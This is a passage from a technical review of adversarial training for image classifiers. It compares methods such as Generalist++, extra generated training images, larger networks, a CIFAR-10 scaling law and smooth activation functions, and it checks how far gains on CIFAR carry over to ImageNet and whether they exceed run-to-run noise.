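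Wang and colleagues tested their method, Generalist++, on ImageNet. Generalist++ changes the weight update more than the loss. It trains two copies of a network side by side, one on clean images and one on attacked images, each with the ordinary classification loss. A third set of weights is a running average of the two copies' weights. After a warm-up period (75 of 120 epochs on CIFAR), the method regularly copies the averaged weights back into both networks to keep them from drifting too far apart. The averaged network is used after training and is no larger than a normal one.

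The table shows the gains over PGD training in percentage points. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, at 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. The last column gives the share of the remaining robust error that the method removes.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | +4.77 | +1.70 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-32-10 | +3.71 | +6.80 | 12.6% |
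| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | +2.87 | +0.09 | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-32-10 | +8.92 | +1.22 | 1.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | +1.46 | +0.92 | 1.4% |
| ImageNet | WRN-50-2 | +0.46 | +1.46 | 2.4% |

Taken at face value, the gain carries over to ImageNet, where it is larger than on CIFAR-100 but smaller than on CIFAR-10. The 6.80-point gain on CIFAR-10 is the outlier, and it is measured against a weak baseline of 46.11%. *Robust Alignment* reports 50.96% for a slightly smaller network, and against that figure the gain would be about two points.

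The ImageNet baselines in Wang and colleagues' table are probably networks that other people trained. The table lists PGD training at 64.02% clean and 34.96% robust accuracy with ResNet-50, and at 68.46% and 38.14% with WRN-50-2. Mao and colleagues list released networks with exactly these scores, and the ResNet-50 baseline for Fast training also matches a released network to the second decimal. Wang and colleagues doubled the number of epochs for their own ImageNet runs, so the comparison mixes the effect of the new method with that of a different training recipe.

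The training recipe could explain part of Generalist++'s advantage in clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with plain adversarial training and reached 65.1% clean and 34.9% robust accuracy. Compared with this network, Generalist++ still gains about one point of robust accuracy, but its advantage in clean accuracy shrinks from 1.46 points to 0.4.

A second version of Generalist++ replaces the copy trained on clean images with one trained on ℓ2 attacks, and a third uses all three copies. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the ℓ∞ scores of the three versions range from 43.23% to 46.24%. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, they are 35.88%, 35.86% and 35.88%, a difference of one test image. If the division of labour between the copies produced the gain, the choice of copies would probably make some difference. The versions also share weight averaging and longer training, either of which could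 raise the score on its own. A plain PGD run with the same number of epochs and the same averaging would show whether the division of labour contributes to the gain.

ResNet-50 gained robust accuracy because it classifies more clean images correctly and still gets some of those additional images right under attack. Its resistance to perturbations didn't improve either, since clean accuracy rose by more than robust accuracy and boundary error went up from 29.1% to 29.6%. With WRN-50-2, boundary error instead fell by one point.

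### Can a gain of one point be told from chance?

Wang and colleagues report one score per method and omit standard deviations, which they consider negligible because they are below 0.5 points. But a standard deviation just under 0.5 isn't negligible next to a gain of 0.92. If both methods had a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.7.

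Measured values are usually lower. The table gives standard deviations of robust accuracy across repeated runs. The ImageNet figures come from Peng and colleagues, who trained ResNet-50 and four successive modifications of it three times each and attacked every trained network three times. The single-step figures for CIFAR-10, at radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 10/255, come from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) and exclude the runs that collapsed. The rest are from *Robust Alignment*.

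| Dataset | Training | Network | Attack | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | WRN-28-10 | AutoAttack | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single-step | WRN-28-10 | AutoAttack | 0.12 to 0.89 |
| Tiny ImageNet | TRADES | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | Single-step | ResNet-50 and variants | Ten-step PGD, 4/255 | 0.10 to 0.31 |

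Training runs don't seem to vary more on ImageNet than on CIFAR. Peng and colleagues' five standard deviations average about 0.21 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.21 × √2 ≈ 0.30. By this measure alone, a gain of 0.92 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

But Peng and colleagues attacked all 50,000 validation images, whereas Wang and colleagues used 5,000. The choice of test images adds an error of its own. Let $q$ be the share of images on which exactly one of the two networks withstands the attack, $g$ the gain as a fraction, and $n$ the number of images. The standard error of the gain is then

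$$\sqrt{\frac{q - g^2}{n}}.$$

Papers rarely publish $q$. If it were 10%, the standard error would be 0.45 points for 5,000 images. Together with the variation between training runs, this makes

$$\sqrt{0.30^2 + 0.45^2} \approx 0.54 \text{ points}.$$

The ResNet-50 gain of 0.92 points is 1.7 times this error and could well be due to chance, while the WRN-50-2 gain of 1.46 points is 2.7 times the error and probably isn't. In general, a single pair of ImageNet runs tested on 5,000 images is enough to establish a two-point gain but not a one-point gain. This rule is rough because the estimate of variation between runs comes from a few repeats of single-step training. It also accounts only for chance, and testing on more images would not correct for a baseline trained with a different recipe.

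By the same calculation, training each network three times would reduce the combined error from 0.54 to about 0.48 points, while testing a single pair of networks on all 50,000 images would reduce it to about 0.33. The larger test also takes far less compute. At the speed Croce and colleagues measured for a small ResNet-18, AutoAttack would need about 16 hours for the full validation set, while one two-step training run of ResNet-50 would take an estimated 570 GPU hours.

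## More training images and larger models

More images and larger networks have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 far more than new training losses, which rarely add more than two or three points. In 2020 a large network trained only on CIFAR-10's own images reached 57.14%, and by 2024 the best score was 73.71%. Larger networks clearly help on ImageNet too, possibly more than on CIFAR for the same increase in compute. The effect of extra images on ImageNet is harder to judge because the runs that used them also changed the network and the training recipe.

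### Why robust training needs more images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning, even in a simple setting. In their model, an input is a list of $d$ numbers from one of two classes, $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. Each input equals $y\theta^*$, the centre of its class, plus independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. The coordinates of $\theta^*$ have a typical size of 1, and $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

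One labelled example is then enough for ordinary classification. The learner multiplies the example by its label, uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier, and gets at most 1% of new inputs wrong. To be equally accurate against an attacker with ℓ∞ radius $\varepsilon$, the same kind of classifier needs an average over about

$$n \approx c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

examples, where $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ isn't too small. Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound that is smaller only by a factor of about $\log d$. With fewer examples than that, every learning algorithm does little better than guessing under attack.

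An invented case shows how the extra examples help. Suppose $d$ = 10,000, $\sigma$ = 5, and every coordinate of $\theta^*$ is 1 or −1. A classifier built from one example has weights of ±1 plus noise of size 5. On a clean input, this noise mostly cancels out. The score favors the correct class by about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,500, so mistakes are very rare. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.25 can move them all against the signs of their noisy weights. This lowers the score by about 10,200 and fools the classifier on about half of all inputs. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in the weights from 5 to 1, and the same attack then lowers the score by only 2,900.

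An ImageNet input has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR input, which multiplies $\sqrt{d}$ in the formula by seven. The usual radius is half as large, which divides $\varepsilon^2$ by four. Together, these changes raise the number of examples by a factor of 1.75. I would not read this as a forecast, though, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent and the noise in the model grows with $d$.

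The theorem also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is 1 or −1 and the noise flips some of them. Linear classifiers again need many examples, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to 1 or −1 removes any small perturbation and needs only one example. MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, resembles this second model. Natural photographs have no such easy fix, but they don't follow the first model either.

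The experiments give more direct evidence about CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on it that classified almost every attacked training image correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images and about 87% of clean ones. The network had enough capacity to fit the attacked training images, but the robustness it learned from 50,000 images did not generalize well to the test set.

Additional training images don't always need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does. The stability part measures whether a perturbation changes the network's answer, so it can be trained on unlabeled images. They reported gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues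 that a larger training set can widen the gap between robust and ordinary networks.

### Four steps on CIFAR-10

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) added outside photographs to CIFAR-10 and used an ordinary classifier's predictions as their labels. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021) replaced these photographs with images from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang et al., 2023) kept almost the same training method but switched to a newer diffusion model, EDM. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) trained a larger network on images from three generators.

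| Work | Network | Added images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | outside photographs, guessed labels | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 100 million generated | 66.11% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

Each row changes something besides the number of images. The network in the second row is about seven times as large as the one in the first. The third row uses half as many images as the second, but they are of higher quality. The last row has a larger network and more images, and training ran through 500 million samples, so it used many of the generated images twice.

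### Separating images from network size

Wang and colleagues also made the comparison missing from this table by training a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of generated images and the same number of training steps. Every run lasted 400 epochs of 50,000 images each. In runs that used generated images, most of the images in each epoch were generated. The next table gives robust accuracy at the best point in training and at the end.

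| Generated images | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 10 million | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Fifty million generated images added 10.2 points to the best checkpoint and 19.2 points to the last one. So nearly half the gain at the last checkpoint comes from preventing robust overfitting, which early stopping could also have done. The other ten points are far larger than the variation between runs, since five repeats of the run with one million images had a standard deviation of only 0.12.

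The first 500,000 images add 8.4 points, and the next 49.5 million add only 1.8. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the WRN-28-10, which can't make use of all the images.

Generated images also make longer training worthwhile. Without them, doubling the run from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best score from 54.57% to 53.13%. With 20 million generated images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised it from 63.69% to 67.31%. Part of the apparent gain from data in the record runs therefore comes from extra compute, which would not have helped with only the original 50,000 images.

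The effect of network size is smaller. With one million generated images and the same 400 epochs, moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 added 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on CIFAR-100. One path from the smallest setup to the 2023 record goes like this:

| Change | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, no generated images | 54.37% | |
| Add 50 million generated images | 64.53% | +10.2 |
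| Train for 1,600 epochs with larger batches | 67.17% | +2.6 |
| Switch to WRN-70-16, 2,000 epochs | 70.69% | +3.5 |

The order matters because enlarging the network first, while training only on the original images, would have produced a smaller gain. Still, more than half of the 16.3-point gain comes from the additional images.

### How good the images have to be

Researchers usually measure the quality of generated images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares their statistics with those of real images. A lower FID is better. Wang and colleagues varied the FID by changing the number of steps the diffusion model takes per image, using one million images each time. With five steps, the FID was 35.5 and the classifier's robust accuracy was 57.8%. With ten steps, the FID fell to 2.5 and robust accuracy rose to 62.8%. With twenty steps, they were 1.8 and 63.35%.

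Even low-quality generated images raised robust accuracy by over three points compared with using none. When the images were already good, small improvements in quality still helped. Labelling also mattered. Images from a class-conditional generator gave 63.35%, while images generated without a specified class and labelled afterwards gave 62.45% at nearly the same FID.

Better images can replace a much larger number of worse ones. Gowal and colleagues needed 100 million images and 2,000 epochs to train a WRN-28-10 to 63.38% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues matched that with one million images and 400 epochs. They also filtered their images, generating five million and keeping the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier recognized best.

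### Generated images on Tiny ImageNet

Wang and colleagues did their closest test to ImageNet on Tiny ImageNet, where they tried two image generators. One was trained only on Tiny ImageNet's training images. The other was trained on all of ImageNet and used to generate images only from Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes. All runs in the table use a WRN-28-10 and a perturbation radius of 8/255, and the runs with generated images add one million of them.

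| Dataset | Generator learned from | Without | With | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 54.37% | 63.35% | 19.7% |
| SVHN | SVHN | 56.83% | 61.85% | 11.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet | 21.56% | 23.40% | 2.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet | 21.56% | 31.30% | 12.4% |

The baselines for SVHN and Tiny ImageNet come from Gowal and colleagues, so only the CIFAR-10 row is fully controlled. On SVHN, the run with added images was also twice as long.

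The 9.7-point gain on Tiny ImageNet is weak evidence that the CIFAR result carries over to ImageNet, because the generator had learned from roughly 1,280 photographs of each class, while the classifier's own training set has 500. Much of the gain probably came from real photographs that reached the classifier through the generator. Someone training on ImageNet with an ImageNet generator has no such extra photographs. The Tiny ImageNet row above, where the gain was 1.8 points, is closer to that situation.

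On CIFAR-10, though, images from a generator trained without any outside photographs raised robust accuracy by nine points. It isn't clear why generated images helped so little on Tiny ImageNet. A weaker generator seems a more likely reason than the small number of images per class, because Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes of larger, more varied pictures are harder to generate than CIFAR's. The number of images per class can't be the whole reason, since CIFAR-100 also has only 500 per class and a WRN-28-10 trained with a million generated images reached 35.65% there. Peng and colleagues got ten points less from the same network with TRADES and no added images.

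### What stands in the way on ImageNet

The CIFAR-10 recipe uses 50 million generated images, or 1,000 for every original. The same ratio on ImageNet would require 1.28 billion much larger images, each taking about 20 steps of a large diffusion model to generate. Even a ratio of 20 to 1, which gave most of the benefit on CIFAR-10, would require about 26 million images.

The second obstacle is the quality of the generated images. An ImageNet generator has to draw 1,000 classes, many of them hard to tell apart, and if it draws the wrong breed of dog, the training image has the wrong label. Filtering the images with a classifier helps only if the classifier can tell the breeds apart, and it removes unusual but correct images along with the bad ones.

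The training compute is less of an obstacle than one might expect, because the CIFAR records are no longer cheap. Bartoldson and colleagues put their best run at over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B needs 15.4 billion multiply-adds per image, so 300 passes over ImageNet with two attack steps come to

$$2 \times 15.4\times10^9 \times 7 \times 384\times10^6 \approx 8\times10^{19}$$

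operations, where 7 is the number of forward passes that one update is worth. The CIFAR-10 record took more than ten times as much. Anyone who finds that a CIFAR method "doesn't scale" should check whether the ImageNet run got anything like the same compute.

ImageNet training may not lack images. ImageNet has 1.28 million, and on CIFAR-10 the gains had nearly levelled off by half a million. If the total number matters, generated images should add little on ImageNet. But if the number per class matters, ImageNet is shorter of images than CIFAR-10 was at the start, with 1,280 per class against 5,000. A first test that needs little extra compute would be to track robust accuracy on training and test images during an ordinary ImageNet run. A gap close to the 50 points that Schmidt and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 would be a good reason to try generated images.

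A diffusion model may also be useful without generating so many images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier to bring its internal representations closer to those of a diffusion model, and reports consistent gains across its datasets.

### Larger networks on ImageNet

The evidence on network size is better. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, adversarially trained ResNets of increasing depth on ImageNet, using 30 attack steps and a radius of 16/255. Going from 152 layers to 338 raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, while the same change in ordinary training raised clean accuracy by only 0.5. Clean accuracy in ordinary training had nearly stopped improving at 200 layers, but robust accuracy in adversarial training was still rising at 638, the deepest network they tried. That network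 was also 6.1 points more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained ResNet-152.

The networks' absolute scores look surprisingly high for such a large radius because the attack was targeted, though it was thorough, with 2,000 steps. The comparison between depths should be more reliable than the scores themselves, since every network was tested against the same attack.

The next table compares this with other pairs in which one team trained a smaller and a larger network by the same method. The ImageNet pair at 4/255 comes from *Adversarial Training for Free!*, and its compute ratio is based on training times. The other ratios are estimates based on each network's layers.

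| Dataset | Networks | Compute ratio | Gain in points | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | 7.4 | 2.2 | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 4.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 6.2% |
| ImageNet, 16/255, targeted | ResNet-152 to ResNet-338 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.2% |

In all four pairs, the larger model removes a similar share of the remaining error, but this takes seven times the compute on CIFAR and little more than twice on ImageNet. Larger models seem to help on both datasets, and to help more on ImageNet for the same increase in compute. This makes sense because WRN-28-10 and ResNet-50 need about the same computation per image, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of ten, so the networks people use on CIFAR are already large for the task.

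I'd put limited weight on the exact ratios because there are only four pairs, from three teams that used three different attacks, and the CIFAR networks were trained with generated images. But Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt results point the same way. In long training runs with two attack steps, the small version reached 49.5% and ConvNeXt-B reached 56.1%.

Xie and Yuille attribute their result to underfitting and consider a ResNet-152 too small to fit ImageNet's attacked images. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 have the opposite problem: they fit the attacked training images almost perfectly but fail on new ones. If both descriptions are right, a researcher with a fixed budget should use it for more training images on CIFAR and a larger network on ImageNet, and ranking the two options on CIFAR would be misleading for ImageNet.

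### The large ARES models

Liu and colleagues, who studied training settings on ImageNet, also released some of the strongest ImageNet networks under the name ARES. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) rechecked four of them at 4/255 on the 1,000 images Liu and colleagues used.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
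|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Robust accuracy rises by 20 points as the number of parameters grows 4.4-fold. Size can't be credited with the whole gain, because the four networks belong to four families and their training differed. Reznik and colleagues note that the ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule, while the other three trained for 300 epochs with stronger augmentation. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, the only two networks of equal size, differ by 2.2 points.

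The scores also depend on the test images. On RobustBench's 5,000 images, Swin-L scores 59.56% and ConvNeXt-L 58.48%, which are 2.7 and 1.6 points lower than their scores on 1,000 images. A score near 60% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so differences of this size are unsurprising, but they are as large as many of the gains claimed in papers.

### Training on web-scale data

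In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe AdvXL, the most ambitious attempt to scale up training data and model size together. They trained vision transformers with up to about a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion captioned web images. Their largest model reached about 71% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous ℓ∞ record.

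To make this affordable, AdvXL splits training into two stages. The first and longer one uses weak attacks and a reduced version of each image. The second is short and uses stronger attacks at full resolution. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) follows a similar plan for a model that matches images to captions, and its settings show how much such a plan can save. The first stage uses 112×112 images and two attack steps, and the second uses 224×224 images and three. A small image has a quarter of the pixels, and two attack steps take three gradient computations instead of four, so an update in the first stage takes roughly

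$$\tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 \approx 19\%$$

of the compute of one in the second. A third stage raises the radius to 8/255.

This kind of training uses captions instead of class labels. In *Double Visual Defense*, a fixed text network, pretrained on clean data, turns each caption into a list of numbers, and the image network learns to produce a matching list even when the image is under attack. This avoids the labelling problem that Carmon and colleagues solved with guessed labels. Half the captions in *Double Visual Defense* were written by a model, so this training also uses generated data, in the form of text.

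AdvXL's 11.4-point gain is about the size of the gain from generated images on CIFAR-10, but the additional images may not be the only cause. Compared with the Swin-L that held the previous record, AdvXL's largest model has about five times as many parameters, a different architecture and a different training recipe, and it learned from about a thousand times as many images. The result shows that ImageNet robustness had not reached a limit at 60%. Measuring how much the images contributed would require training the same network on ImageNet alone for the same number of updates.

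### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

A scaling law predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted one to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight wide ResNets with between 6 and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, each of which the network saw essentially once. Seven generator settings covered FIDs from 1.65 to 35.5. With $N$ for the number of parameters, $D$ for the number of images and $F$ for the FID, their main fit is

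$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

$L$ is the TRADES loss on attacked test images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. The third remains however large both become, and it's smaller when the generated images are better. A straight line converts the loss to robust accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

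This is accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about a point higher than under AutoAttack.

For the record run, with 366 million parameters, 500 million samples and an FID of about 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. They add up to 0.695, which gives a predicted accuracy of 73.6%. The network scored 73.71% under the harder AutoAttack, so the law's prediction was slightly low. This may be because the record run mixed in real CIFAR-10 images, while the runs used to fit the law did not.

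By the same calculation, further scaling would gain little. Doubling the number of images would add 0.8 points, and doubling the network size would add 0.7. With unlimited images of this quality and an unlimited network, accuracy would level off at about 84%. Perfect images, with an FID of zero, would raise that limit to 90%, or to 87% under a second formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted, whose final term is 0.52 instead of 0.48. These limits are extrapolated far beyond any network they trained, so they are uncertain by at least a few points.

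The law also implies that the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. With ten times the compute, the network should be three times as large and the dataset about 3.3 times as large. By this standard, the 2023 record network was too large for its data. With the same compute, a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters scored 71.59%, about a point more than the earlier WRN-70-16 with 267 million. Using a network half the optimal size and training it longer to compensate takes only about 10% more compute, which is worthwhile if the classifier has to be run many times.

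### Images that no longer show their label

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the ceiling is below 100% because some attacked images no longer show the object named in their label. Three members of their team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network had misclassified. The three team members also classified the clean originals.

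On the attacked images the three averaged about 64%, roughly 25 percentage points lower than on the originals. If they had classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters recognized it or one did with high confidence, which left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had in effect changed the object shown. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

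The agreement between the two 90% figures is suggestive, but three raters from one laboratory are a small sample. They also misjudged about 11% of the clean originals, which accounts for roughly three of the 9.5 points they lost, so the human ceiling is partly due to hard photographs rather than attacks. The attack was also aimed at one particular network. Attacking a stronger network would produce different images, possibly with more that deceive people.

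Robust accuracy on ImageNet will have its own ceiling, and there's no reason to expect it to be 90%. The perturbation radius is half as large as on CIFAR, which should leave more attacked images recognizable. But ImageNet also has many near-identical classes, and even Swin-L misclassifies a fifth of the clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues in which small perturbations of ImageNet pictures changed what people saw, but leave the effect on ImageNet scores to later studies.

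### Scaling laws on ImageNet

Bartoldson and colleagues also suggest testing their scaling law on vision transformers on ImageNet. Its constants describe wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, so we can't assume they hold for another dataset. If ImageNet networks do underfit, the network-size term should be larger than the data term there, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 record run.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, fit a scaling law on ImageNet, but for a different kind of robustness. They tested 36 existing vision models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, with attacks that need no access to the model's internals, such as geometric patterns laid over the picture, random noise and changes of style. Ten times the training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 points on average, and ten times the model size lowered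 it by 13.4.

This ordering only weakly supports the idea that model size matters more than data on ImageNet. Larger models in the collection also tended to have more data, with a correlation of 0.59, and most of the models had no adversarial training. Such models have almost no robust accuracy under AutoAttack, however well they do against patterns and noise.

Fitting a law for adversarial training itself on ImageNet would take a lot of compute but is feasible. The core of the CIFAR-10 fit used 40 runs, from eight networks and five dataset sizes. Forty two-step runs of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet would take about 23,000 GPU hours at the rate estimated earlier, close to what Singh and colleagues used for their whole study. Runs on part of the data would take less, and larger networks would take more. The dataset sizes would also have to go beyond ImageNet's 1.28 million images, because we couldn't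 learn the effect of adding more images from a law fitted only below that number.

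## Network architecture and activation functions

Redesigning a ResNet-50 with almost no extra parameters raised its robust accuracy on ImageNet by about nine points, but the same redesign added only one point on CIFAR-10. Wide ResNets have held most of the top places on CIFAR for years, whereas the most robust networks trained only on ImageNet are ConvNeXt and Swin networks. Researchers developed several architectural changes on ImageNet before trying them on CIFAR, so those results test whether gains carry over from ImageNet to CIFAR. Most of the changes helped on CIFAR too, but by much less.

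### The main network families

- ResNet is a convolutional network made of blocks, each of which adds its input to its output. The ImageNet versions have four stages, and each new stage halves the width and height of the grid.
- WideResNet (WRN) is a ResNet with many more channels. The CIFAR versions have three stages.
- The vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches, usually of 16×16 pixels, and turns each one into a list of numbers. Its attention layers then let every patch draw information from all the others. DeiT-S is a small ViT with a training recipe that needs only ImageNet.
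- Swin is a transformer that limits attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages, so its grid shrinks as a ResNet's does.
- XCiT is a transformer whose attention works between channels instead of between patches, which takes less computation when there are many patches.
- ConvNeXt is a ResNet with design choices borrowed from transformers, including an input layer that cuts the image into 4×4 patches.

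### Smooth activation functions

After most layers, a network passes each value through an activation function. ResNets normally use ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Its gradient is 1 for an input of 0.01 and 0 for an input of −0.01, so a tiny change to an image can switch part of the gradient on or off. Adversarial training uses gradients to attack the image and to update the weights, and these jumps can harm both steps.

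Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, replaced ReLU with smooth functions that closely resemble it. One of them is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\big(1 + e^{\alpha x}\big), \qquad f'(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}.$$

With $\alpha = 10$, the gradients at 0.01 and −0.01 are 0.52 and 0.48. To find out where the smoother gradient helps, Xie and colleagues kept ReLU for computing the network's outputs and used $f'$ only when computing gradients. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one-step attacks and tested it with 200-step PGD at 4/255:

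| Smooth gradient used for | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| The attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| The weight update | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The smooth function helped more in the weight update than in the attack. Using it for the outputs as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%. The best function tested was SiLU, which multiplies $x$ by $1/(1+e^{-x})$. It reached 42.3%, compared with 39.4% for a ReLU network with three times as many layers.

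SiLU and ReLU also differ for negative inputs, where SiLU's output isn't zero. To rule this out as the explanation, Xie and colleagues built a smooth function that is zero for all negative inputs, and it still reached 40.3% robust accuracy. They also tested ELU, which is smooth at only one setting of its parameter. Robust accuracy was 41.1% at that setting and fell to 33.2% as they moved away from it, while a version of ELU that stays smooth lost at most 0.5 points. Both tests support smoothness as the cause of the difference in robustness.

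The gain from replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function depends on the baseline. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, switched to GELU and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.4% to 35.5%. But Singh and colleagues list another team's ReLU ResNet-50, trained with three attack steps, at 33.2%, so the 26.4% baseline was probably weak. Peng and colleagues started from a different one-step recipe and measured much smaller gains.

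The next table compares the gains on the two datasets. The ImageNet scores from Xie and colleagues and from Peng and colleagues are based on PGD attacks, and the other scores are based on AutoAttack or a similar combination of strong attacks.

| Dataset | Study | Network | Attack steps in training | SiLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Xie and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 1 | +9.3 | – |
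| ImageNet | Bai and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 1 | – | +9.1 |
| ImageNet | Peng and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 1 | +3.5 | +2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Xie and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 1 | large loss | +0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 10 | +0.8 | – |

The last row comes from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020). With 500,000 extra images, SiLU's gain rose to 1.1 points. Ten repeats of the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so these gains are small but probably real.

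Singh and colleagues cite the work of Gowal and colleagues as confirming on CIFAR-10 that smooth activations help, but Gowal and colleagues were more cautious. In their tests, SiLU was the only smooth function that helped reliably, and the ranking of the others changed when they added images. They concluded that ReLU remains a good choice. Xie and colleagues found that SiLU was the best function on ImageNet but significantly worse than ReLU on CIFAR-10, where Softplus gave the largest gain, 2.3 points. Some of the benefit of smooth activations therefore carries over to CIFAR-10, but its size and the ranking of the functions differ between the datasets.

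This may be because smooth gradients mainly help a network fit its training images. In the ImageNet experiment, using them for the weight update lowered the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59. A better fit is valuable if ImageNet networks underfit, as Xie and Yuille believe, but less so on CIFAR-10, where overfitting is the bigger problem.

### One set of design rules on both datasets

Peng and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of architectures on CIFAR and ImageNet. They chose their design rules on ImageNet, using one-step training, and then applied them to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

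Their first rule concerns depth and width. For a network with $n$ stages, let $D_i$ be the number of blocks in stage $i$ and $W_i$ the number of channels in its 3×3 convolutions. Their width-depth ratio leaves out the last stage:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}$$

A ResNet-50 has widths of 64, 128 and 256 and depths of 3, 4 and 6 in its first three stages, so its width-to-depth ratios are about 21, 32 and 43, with an average of 32. Peng and colleagues trained many randomly chosen networks and found that the best ones had average ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. Their redesigned ResNet-50 has widths of 36, 72 and 140 and depths of 5, 8 and 13, for an average ratio of 9. It is deeper and narrower than the original, with about the same number of parameters.

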